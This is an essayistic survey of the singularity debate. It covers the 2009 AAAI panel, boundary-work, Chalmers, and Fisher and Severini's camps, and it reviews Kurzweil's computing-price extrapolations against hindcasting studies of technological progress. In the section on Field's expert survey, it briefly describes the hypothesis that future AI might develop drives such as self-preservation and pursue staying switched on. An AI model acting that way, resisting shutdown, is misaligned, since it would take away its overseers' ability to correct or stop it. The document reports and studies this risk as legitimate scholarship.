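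In the interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described the panel as "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". This scepticism covered an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They named Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian view. They also reported a suggestion that researchers should tell people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and turn attention to nearer problems. The panel listed privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability for machines' decisions among these problems.

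This is good evidence of what leading researchers thought in 2009, but much weaker evidence that they were right. Horvitz and Selman gave no vote count and no argument against Good's mechanism. They mentioned sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" with the public, but did not explain it. They did say that AI scientists openly called progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress was a reason to doubt that a singularity was near, but it was weak evidence about how fast a machine that could do AI research could improve itself. Some panelists wanted more technical work to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish its different forms, which suggests that they considered the idea unclear but not worthless.

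The panel was also doing what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn calls *boundary-work*. Philosophers had long disagreed about what separates science from everything else. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists draw the line in practice, especially in front of the public. He found that they describe science using selected characteristics that make a rival activity look unscientific. Scientists who succeed at this gain authority and career opportunities, deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference.

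Gieryn's first example is John Tyndall, who lectured on science at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and competed with the clergy and engineers for public respect. The clergy had great influence over education, and they credited the nation's prayers when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid. Tyndall encouraged an experiment, which never took place, to compare death rates at a hospital before and after a national day of prayer for its patients. Engineers were rivals because many Britons believed that practical men had built the steam engine and the telegraph without help from science. Tyndall's descriptions of science were fair, but he chose them to suit the rival. He stressed experiment and usefulness when he contrasted science with religion, and theory when he contrasted it with engineering.

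In the AAAI panel's report, Horvitz and Selman likewise separated scientists from the public, futurists and science-fiction writers, and discussed how the scientists might educate the others. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". But the outsiders were not all amateurs, since Good, Vinge and Moravec were academics.

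Defenders of the singularity do boundary-work too. Eden complained that critics of AI risk had tried to make the whole debate look illegitimate, citing an American think-tank that had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". But Eden also draws a line when he separates scientific hypotheses from the "pulp" singularities of film, and he puts his colleagues on the respectable side. This isn't dishonest, since a professional society has to say which claims its members support, and a scholar may fairly refuse to defend the claims in *Terminator*. Gieryn's concept of boundary-work helps explain why people draw such lines, but whether they have placed a claim correctly depends on the evidence for it.

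### Chalmers and *Singularity Hypotheses*

After people around the Singularity Institute invited the philosopher David Chalmers to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, he noticed how little academics had written about the subject. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) remarked that it had not interested philosophers, cognitive scientists or AI researchers, though one would expect it to. Good's article had gone largely unappreciated, and most later discussion had taken place on the internet, in popular books and media, and at the institute's workshops. He suggested that "the highly speculative flavor" of the idea was perhaps responsible. He called the resistance a shame, because even a small chance of so important an event would justify thinking about it. He also listed exceptions, including Bostrom, Hanson, Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had organised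 symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and Stanford in 2000.

The subject's speculative nature can't fully explain why mainstream AI researchers debated the singularity less than outsiders did, since philosophers argue at length about brains in vats and physicists publish papers on the fate of the universe in trillions of years. Walsh gives two further reasons. Many of the singularity's proponents came from outside the field, and people associated the idea with life extension and with transhumanism, the movement to take human beings beyond their biological limits. He thinks these associations distracted researchers from a fundamental question about whether machines could rapidly improve their own intelligence, though he doubts that they could.

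On the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers's talk contained no philosophical analysis and simply stated its premises. Anyone who makes a novel claim, he wrote, must give positive reasons for it rather than leave others to prove it wrong. That demand is fair, and the published paper does more to meet it than Pigliucci's description of the talk suggests, since Chalmers argues separately for each of his main premises. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then ran a symposium on the paper. Chalmers counts 26 contributions in his reply, and Awret, introducing them, lists Dennett, McDermott and Goertzel among the writers in the first of two special issues and Kurzweil in the second. The Australian National University's record of the paper lists 427 citations. Yet Chalmers acknowledged that others had discussed his main themes many times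 before, especially outside universities, so he was bringing an existing debate to philosophers and scientists.

Eden and his colleagues attempted something similar. They organised sessions on the singularity at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, in Barcelona in July 2009 and in Munich in October 2010. Afterwards, they thought a proper debate on the merits had yet to happen. They then invited experts with opposing views to write essays for the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, and asked known critics of each essay for a short rebuttal to print after it. Eden calls the book the first peer-reviewed collection on superintelligence and considers the rebuttals crucial.

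The rebuttals were good at exposing weak steps in an argument, as Vinge's answer to Bringsjord and his colleagues showed, but they could not supply missing measurements. The conference sessions may also have attracted a narrow range of opinion. Eden reports that no participant argued for ignoring the risks of AI, although critics of that kind were easy to find elsewhere. The editors did include one important group of sceptics by reprinting the AAAI panel's report, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). In a comment printed with it, the commenter predicted that more and more people would join the endeavour, "mostly for happy reasons", so that nobody would need to "cry in the wilderness" for help.

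### From "singularity" to AGI

Many people who took up the subject after 2010 avoided the word "singularity" and wrote instead about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks, or about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. The new terms sounded less like prophecy. They also separated two claims that "singularity" had combined, one about a level of ability and the other about a process, either of which could occur without the other. Other writers kept Good's phrase "intelligence explosion", as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) does.

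By March 2025, AAAI itself had given AGI a chapter in its report on the future of AI research, alongside chapters on hardware and robotics (AAAI 2025). AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) lists Horvitz, who had co-chaired the panel of 2008–09, among three experts who discussed AGI in a video made to accompany the report. Even so, 76 per cent of the 475 researchers whom AAAI surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. These researchers were assessing a technical method, whereas the 2008–09 panel had discussed how to calm the public.

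The idea of a singularity also spread to the companies that build the leading AI systems. Kurzweil went to work at Google. Altman wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything", and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, predicted exponential technological growth in his book *The Coming Wave*. In the summer of 2026 Altman and Musk said that the singularity had begun, and in September Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists from the AI laboratories published a joint paper on AI that speeds up its own development.

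Critics continued to dismiss the idea, but their targets were now insiders. When several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years, the computer scientist Cal Newport replied, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could create a superintelligent machine. In Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan traces the story of a coming superintelligence to "particular corridors of power" and denies that it has much to do with scientific consensus. In 2009 sceptics distrusted the idea partly because its advocates were outside the field, and by the end of 2025 some distrusted it because its advocates had so much power within the field, but neither reason bears on whether machines can improve machines.

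### Fisher and Severini on the two camps

Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think the disagreement is mostly not technical. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they leave aside whether AGI would be good or bad and ask why people disagree about whether it will transform society. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who think it will, and "skeptics", who doubt it, and then divide each camp by how certain its members claim to be.

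| Position | What its holders believe | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | AI will inevitably transform society | Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman, Suleyman |
| Weak transformationalist | The transformation is likely but not guaranteed | Bostrom |
| Weak skeptic | Long-run forecasting is worthwhile, but the transformationalists use the wrong models or rates | Theodore Modis, Graeme Snooks |
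| Strong skeptic | Nobody can make meaningful long-run forecasts, or they should not be a priority | Margaret Boden, Daron Acemoglu |

Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, had also sat on the AAAI panel. Acemoglu, an economist, limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years. The divisions are useful because they show that Modis, who fits S-curves to long historical trends, is closer to Kurzweil's methods than to Boden's doubts. The table is less reliable as a record of individuals' views. Vinge, for instance, listed signs that would show a singularity was not coming, which does not fit well with thinking it inevitable.

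Fisher and Severini say the two camps disagree on three questions: whether people can create non-biological intelligence and would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast technology, and whether technological growth will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate. They think none of the answers can be proved scientifically, and describe the debate as a philosophical disagreement about history and technology. They also think both camps rely more on metaphors and "folk theories" than on technical knowledge.

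Their claim is too strong, and their own study contains some of the best evidence against it. They report a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity, the progress made for a given research effort, halves about every 13 years. This measurement bears directly on whether growth will accelerate. It doesn't settle the question, because progress could continue at a steady rate if research effort doubled every 13 years. Machines that did research might supply the extra effort, and people can investigate how much they supply.

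Forecasts from a stated model can also be tested and found wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini compare this with a rate of about 92 per cent in the United States today. The case shows, as they argue, that S-curves are no more a law of nature than Kurzweil's exponentials.

A forecast can often be made without answering the philosophical question of whether a machine could really think. Chalmers sets aside several philosophers' objections by measuring intelligence through behaviour. If a machine designs better machines, the consequences for the world follow even if it has no understanding or consciousness. The question would still matter a great deal to someone who hoped to live on as a copy in software.

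Selman reported in his slides that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years of the panel, mainly because machine perception had started to work. This suggests that the dispute is at least partly empirical.

The strong transformationalists do go beyond their evidence, because no measurement can show that a transformation is inevitable. When data are thin, people have to decide how much weight to give to past failures, a plausible mechanism or the strangeness of a prediction, and reasonable people decide differently. But Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that anyone who thinks AGI is near must assume an unchanging historical process and continued exponential progress. Good's argument depends on neither assumption, and a person might come to think AGI is near by watching what current systems can do.

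Fisher and Severini partly blame academics for the debate's odd methods and vocabulary. They argue that the disciplines best placed to study long-run technological change, above all in the humanities and social sciences, dismissed the questions, especially when they seemed to come from the technology industry. As a result, they say, the debate developed without the "disciplining effects of academic discussion and publication". This is plausible. A referee might well have made Kurzweil give the confidence intervals that Goertzel asked for. But academics never neglected the subject completely, since Modis published mainly in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. And even if historians had paid more attention, they could not have told anyone in 2005 how well neural networks would work with far more computing power.

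### Field's survey of experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked AI experts why they disagree about catastrophic risk from AI ("P(doom)" is slang for its probability). He did not study the date of a singularity, but some of the questions overlap. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics.

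Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. 42 per cent agreed that it is, and the average answer was close to the middle of the scale. Only 27 per cent thought existing methods could produce AGI, but 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstated the danger. The other group saw future AI as an agent that might develop its own drives, such as self-preservation.

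Field also tested how well people knew AI safety terms. About 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

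That conclusion goes beyond the data. The correlation between knowing the term and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers (0.23 squared). The cause could also run the other way, since people who think a danger isn't real rarely read the specialist literature on it. The safety researchers were themselves less familiar than the others with some standard ideas in machine learning.

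The sample is also a problem. About one person in ten replied, and those already interested in AI risk may have been more willing to. Very few respondents were safety researchers, probably seven, since all nine average scores Field gives for that group are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimal places. Most of them came through the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

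Field gave each participant one of four short texts to read, including an essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of technology and a vivid account of near-term AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner. None had a clear effect on participants' opinions. Together with Selman's recollection, this suggests that experts respond more to new results than to a few pages of argument, although five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether an argument can persuade.

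Some of the written comments show that the singularity's reputation still affects how people judge newer forecasts. One participant compared a text's extrapolation to Kurzweil's. Another objected to extending a trend from a graph and wrote, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." This is boundary-work, and it misdescribes science, because demographers and climate scientists extend trends all the time. They also give reasons to think the conditions behind a trend will last, and the participant could fairly have asked for such reasons.

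### Incentives on both sides

Each camp accuses the other of having something to gain. Writers of books about the singularity gain readers by naming an early date, and institutes that study it need donors. AI companies need investors to fund very expensive research before it earns a return, and Brown and Michael say that promises matter most in that situation. The artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) argues that speculation about AI is driven in part by the temptation to exploit the economic and political turmoil around it, and refers to the entrepreneurs' motto "fake it till you make it". Fisher and Severini write that belief in AGI creates a race to be first, and that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be mainly because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

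Sceptics have motives as well. Academics may want to protect their reputations and their field's funding from another round of broken promises, and a scathing dismissal can bring a critic publicity. A larger motive is avoiding regulation. Seth Baum examined how people might use doubts about superintelligence for political ends, in a paper announced in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018). A company that wanted to avoid regulation could encourage those doubts, whatever its own researchers believed. Baum thought that much of the existing scepticism was honest intellectual debate, so his paper is a warning about what could happen and gives no reason to distrust sceptics who have no stake in avoiding regulation.

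A financial interest in AI can push people's claims in opposite directions, so knowing that someone has one often doesn't show which way it would bias their judgement. A company may tell investors that its systems will soon surpass people and tell legislators that they are ordinary software. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some chief executives of warning about AI because regulation would protect them from new competitors. He invests in AI, so he also has a financial interest in whether it is regulated.

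Having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. A company that sells flood insurance profits when people fear floods, but anyone can check the river's level with a gauge. Critics who explain why Kurzweil would want to believe in the singularity still have to examine his graphs, and his supporters still have to answer McDermott's arguments, even if they think he was protecting his profession.

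A speaker's motive matters when other people have to rely on the speaker's word. They then have good reason to ask for the data or an independent check, and to remember that a company can choose which results to publish. Singularity predictions rest partly on facts anyone can look up, such as the past price of a computer chip. They also rest on laboratories' reports of how much of their own research their models now do, for which outsiders usually have only the laboratories' figures.

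## The case for extrapolating technological trends

Kurzweil based his forecast on public records of past computer prices. He published the derivation in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), an essay that appeared four years before *The Singularity Is Near*. He began by arguing that most forecasters wrongly assume change will continue at its present pace, because an exponential curve looks straight over a short period. His example was the Human Genome Project. Critics had pointed out that reading the genome would take thousands of years at the speeds of the day, but the researchers finished slightly ahead of their fifteen-year schedule because sequencing kept getting faster.

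### From computer prices to a formula

Kurzweil took 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and worked out how many calculations per second each one provided per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and found that the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

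Computing machines used five kinds of hardware in succession: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argues that progress with each kind followed an S-curve, which flattened as engineers reached its limits. A new kind then took over, so in his view the successive S-curves formed one long exponential trend. He therefore expected three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend after Moore's law ended, which he thought would happen by 2019.

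This history is a good answer to people who say that growth must stop because transistors cannot shrink for ever. Transistors do have a limit, but growth in computing had already continued after four earlier technologies were replaced. The history also weakens Nordmann's explanation that Moore's law held because chip makers adopted it as a road map. That may be true of the later decades, but computing was getting cheaper for half a century before there was a chip industry. Four changes of hardware are a small sample, though, and don't guarantee a fifth.

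Kurzweil explains the trend by feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, and success attracts more money. He puts this into equations, in which V is computing power per dollar, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and the c's are constants:

- V = c₁W (better knowledge gives proportionally better computers)
- dW/dt = c₂V (knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power)

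Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, adds N, the resources society devotes to computing, which also grow exponentially. Knowledge then grows at the rate c₂NV, and the solution is a *double exponential* of the form exp(k × e^(ct)), in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

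A double exponential eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential, but it is finite at every date. Kurzweil also considered dW/dt = W², whose solution is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date. He rejected it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the data fitted the double exponential.

The equations assume that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, however much people already know, so discoveries never get harder to make. The equations also leave out human researchers. They show that feedback could produce such a curve, but the evidence for the curve has to come from the price data.

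Kurzweil fitted the following formula to those prices, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It gives one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, in 1900, and 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000.

### The brain estimate and the dates

To turn the curve into a date for human-level hardware, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The 2005 appendix uses the rounder figure of 10¹⁶. According to the formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and one cent would buy it around 2037. By about 2049, $1,000 would buy the computing power of ten billion brains.

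The estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain is very uncertain. Kurzweil wrote that simulating the details of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times more than reproducing what each region of the brain does. He argued that even errors of several orders of magnitude in the estimate shift the date by relatively few years. The table tests this claim. Its last two columns start from his date of 2023 and assume constant doubling times instead of his formula.

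| Calculations per second for one brain | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2031–32 | 2033 | 2043 |
| 10²² | 2039 | 2043 | 2063 |

If the brain needs a thousand times more computing power than Kurzweil assumed, his formula delays the predicted date by less than nine years. If it needs a thousand times less, the predicted date moves up to 2013. He is right that so large an error changes the date little, but only while growth stays fast. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, which take ten years if computing power per dollar doubles every year and 25 years if it doubles every two and a half.

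*The Singularity Is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel, extends the price series to 2023. The series starts with the Z2, a German computer from 1939 that performed about 0.0000065 calculations per second per dollar, in 2023 money, and ends with Google's TPU v5e AI chip, at about 130 billion. That is a 20-quadrillion-fold increase, or 54 doublings in 84 years, an average of one every 19 months.

Computing kept getting much cheaper after 2001, but it fell well short of the formula. At 130 billion per dollar, $1,000 bought about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023, where the formula gives 10¹⁶. After allowing for inflation since 2005, the shortfall is roughly fiftyfold, or nearly nine years of progress at one doubling every 19 months. Exponential growth continued, but most of the extra acceleration that Kurzweil expected did not occur.

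The hardware also changed in a way he had not predicted. In a recent version of his chart, the last seven points are all Nvidia graphics processors, which do very many simple calculations at once. They are excellent for training neural networks but of little use for programs that must run one step at a time. A calculation per second on such a chip is therefore not quite equivalent to one on a personal computer in 2001, although the chart plots both on the same curve.

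### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticised the derivation in an MIT Technology Review article, "The Singularity Isn't Near". Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reported that the article came out in the week of that year's Singularity Summit in New York. They granted that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*).

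They pointed out that Kurzweil's law describes past rates of progress, which makes it a trend in Popper's terms, not a law of physics.

Most of Allen and Greaves's article is about software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs suitable software and that there are three ways to get it: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045. They wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also have to know how the parts work together. Similarly, they argued, as McDermott had, that a perfect scan of a brain would not explain thought.

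They doubted that this understanding would grow exponentially, because of what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists look more closely at a natural system, they usually find more to explain and need more specialised knowledge to explain it. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their statement that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more". If so, instruments could improve exponentially while understanding grew slowly.

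Kurzweil answered a week later in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011). He complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book, which Kurzweil wrote specifically to answer such criticisms, including the claim that software was "stuck in the mud". He then made several substantive points.

He compared his law to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but the pressure of the gas is easy to predict. Likewise, nobody can predict which company will make the next advance, although the overall rate of advance is steady. But a gas contains an enormous number of molecules whose behaviour never changes, whereas a few large companies make most advanced chips, and they can run out of money or ideas.

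Against the complexity brake, Kurzweil argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome contains it. By his estimate, the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which describe the brain. The brain therefore can't contain trillions of separately designed circuits and must repeat the same patterns many times. He wrote that a scientist can model the pancreas without modeling every part of every cell in it. His point about the amount of design is sensible, but a short description can still produce something very hard to understand, as with chess, which people have studied for centuries even though its rules fit on a page.

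Kurzweil cited a benchmark by the mathematician Martin Grötschel as evidence of progress in software. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a production-planning problem. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. This is better evidence than Kurzweil's earlier example, the price of speech recognition programs, because it separates software gains from hardware gains. But the benchmark concerns a problem that mathematicians could state exactly, and nobody has done that for intelligence.

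According to AI Impacts, Allen and Greaves gave too little support for readers to evaluate their claims. Their list of routes turned out to be more useful than their judgement of the odds. Developers took the last route on that list when they trained neural networks. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it slows AI only if AI depends on neuroscience. Kurzweil's 2001 essay emphasized brain scans, but it also mentioned training large neural networks and having computers read all the world's literature, which is closer to what happened.

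### Moore's law, Wright's law and 62 technologies

No physical law guarantees that a trend will continue, as Allen and Greaves pointed out, but several researchers have tested how often trends continue in practice.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six published formulas for predicting progress. It uses yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, solar panels and beer, with each series covering between 10 and 39 years.

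Under the general form of *Moore's law*, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year: cost = B × e^(−mt), where t is time and m sets the speed of the decline. Under *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aeroplane manufacture, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles: cost = B × x^(−w), where x is that total. If w = 0.32, for instance, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent.

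Under Moore's law, costs fall over time regardless of what anyone does. Wright's law instead attributes the fall to what people learn by making things, so progress stops if production stops.

Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by *hindcasting*, which means making forecasts from a past date and comparing them with what followed. For each technology, they took every possible year in turn, fitted each formula only to the data before it, forecast the later costs and measured the error. One of the six formulas, which combined Moore's law and Wright's law, fitted the old data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. When Kurzweil published his formula, it had passed only the easier test of matching the twentieth-century prices he had fitted it to.

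Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between individual technologies were about ten times larger than the differences between the laws. A later related study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When the cost forecast from one law was too low, the forecast from the other was usually too low by a similar amount.

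The economist Devendra Sahal suggested why Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, might be hard to tell apart from Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of total production. If total production grows exponentially, as x = A × e^(gt), each law implies the other, with w = m/g. Here g is the growth rate of production, m is the rate at which cost falls over time, and w is the exponent relating cost to production. For example, if production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls by about 10.6 per cent every year. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that Sahal's equation held closely.

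If Wright's law describes the real cause, extending the trend in computing prices to 2045 assumes that customers will keep buying exponentially more chips. If they stopped, prices would fall more slowly. The data can't rule out Wright's law as the cause, because few of the 62 technologies had a substantial fall in production.

Nagy and colleagues found that many technologies improve exponentially and that computing does so faster. They quote Bill Gates's contrary remark that exponential improvement is rare and that people have been "spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". The finding supports Kurzweil's claim that the pattern extends beyond chips, but not acceleration, because the form of Moore's law that did so well in the test has a constant rate of improvement.

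### Trends as random walks

A forecast is more useful with a reliable margin of error, and Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked one out for technology costs in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a statistically significant fall in cost. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity.

Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*:

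y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling), and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. A forecaster who fits a line through all the data treats an unusually high cost as temporary and expects the cost to return to the line. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so the forecaster starts again from the latest cost. Forecast errors therefore build up over time, which Farmer and Lafond think is more realistic.

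They tested forecasts against past data for every technology, starting from every possible year and looking up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast estimated the trend from only the five most recent yearly changes, because many of the series have only 15 or 20 points. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility, the forecast errors for transistors, milk and polystyrene all followed roughly the same distribution. They could therefore use the errors from many technologies to estimate the probability of future outcomes for one. Using prices up to 2013, for example, they estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030.

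Costs fall at very different rates for different technologies. In their data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 per cent a year, while the cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2 per cent. Technologies that improved faster usually had larger shocks. DNA sequencing had the largest shocks, and its cost fell fastest, by about 57 per cent a year.

Two features of the data make the method look better. First, Farmer and Lafond used the complete price history to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster at the starting date could not have done. Coal's price, for example, has risen and fallen by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, but a forecaster who saw it falling might have predicted further declines. Second, many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they cover years of industrial expansion and miss the oil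 crises that followed. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results did not change when they removed various parts of the data.

Extrapolation also has to be compared with the alternatives, mainly expert opinion. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three. Experts may know about a coming breakthrough that past prices don't reflect, but they may also copy one another or have a commercial interest in their forecasts.

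### How large the errors are

Farmer and Lafond's simplest error formula needs only the size of the yearly shocks, σ, the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, m, and the number of years ahead, τ:

variance of the error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from uncertainty about the trend itself, since a small mistake in the slope grows every year. With 20 years of data (m = 20), the formula gives these results:

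| Years ahead | From new shocks | From the uncertain trend | Variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25σ² | 2.5σ |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 15σ² | 3.9σ |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 40σ² | 6.3σ |
| 25 | 25 | 31.25 | 56.25σ² | 7.5σ |

The typical error here is one standard deviation, so about a third of forecasts would miss by more. Forecasting five times as far ahead triples the error. New shocks cause most of the error at five years, while uncertainty about the trend causes most of it at 25 years.

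These figures are slightly too small because a forecaster also has to estimate σ, which multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3) and raises the typical errors to about 2.6σ and 7.9σ. Farmer and Lafond also found that a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another of the same kind. In their extended formula, this can increase the error at 25 years by up to about 40 per cent. Their tests stopped at 20 years, so the 25-year row is itself an extrapolation.

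The cost of transistors, for example, had a trend of −0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale and shocks of 0.24. Over 25 years, the central forecast is a fall by a factor of about 270,000. The typical error is 7.5 × 0.24 = 1.8, or a factor of six either way, so the plausible range runs from 44,000 to 1.6 million. Because the cost falls so fast, an error of a factor of six means the forecast is early or late by only 3.6 years.

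The best argument for Kurzweil's method is that a forecaster with 20 years of data on a fast-improving technology can predict, decades ahead, when it will reach a given price, and expect to be wrong by only a few years. The weakest part of his singularity date is the estimate of the brain's computing power. At the transistor's rate of improvement, an error of a factor of 1,000 in that estimate moves the date by almost 14 years, nearly four times as much as the typical error in the price trend. Kurzweil also published his date of 2045 40 years in advance, twice the longest period that Farmer and Lafond tested.

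### From the cost of computing to intelligence

Both groups of researchers forecast the cost of one unit of a product. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its unit had kept the same function throughout and they had at least ten years of data. A kilowatt-hour easily meets the condition on function. Farmer and Lafond cite television sets as a bad example, because modern sets are so much better than old ones that their price understates the progress. Performance per dollar is acceptable when performance is measured in a stable unit, such as calculations per second.

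Neither database could have included intelligence, which had no agreed unit in 2005 and therefore no price history to extend, so Kurzweil could forecast only the price of calculations. The hindcasts give no error margin for the step from calculations to intelligence, because none of the 62 technologies involved a comparable step. Estimating an error margin for forecasts of machine ability would require a direct measure of what machines can do, with its own record of past scores.

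## Whether the historical curves show acceleration towards a singularity

Computer prices are measured in a fairly stable unit, and the data cover about a century. The more ambitious singularity predictions extrapolate from much longer curves, which trace the history of technology, the human population or even the universe. Whoever draws such a curve must decide what to count and where to start, and those choices often affect the result more than the mathematics does.

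### Modis's 28 milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, compiled the best-known set of historical turning points in the early 2000s. He collected lists of the most important events since the Big Bang from about a dozen sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. As Modis explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the lists contained 302 events, which he grouped by date into 28 clusters, each counted as one milestone. Agriculture is the 19th and the industrial revolution the 25th. The last three date from around 1900 (modern physics, electricity, cars and aeroplanes), 1950 (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) and 1995 (the internet and the human genome sequence).

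Modis wanted to know how much change each milestone brought. He defined a milestone's importance like this:

importance = change introduced × years until the next milestone

He then assumed that all 28 milestones were about equally important. If importance is always 1, the score for change is 1 divided by the number of years to the next milestone, so the scores depend only on the dates. The cluster of 1900 came 50 years before the next one, so it scores 1/50, or 0.02. The cluster of 1950 scores 1/45, or about 0.022.

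Kurzweil plotted the milestones in four charts near the start of *The Singularity Is Near*, as evidence that change has been speeding up throughout history. Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. He fitted two curves to the scores. In the exponential fit, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before. In the logistic fit, the change per milestone rises, peaks and falls again, like the slope of an S-curve. The two fits give very different dates for the next five milestones:

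| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
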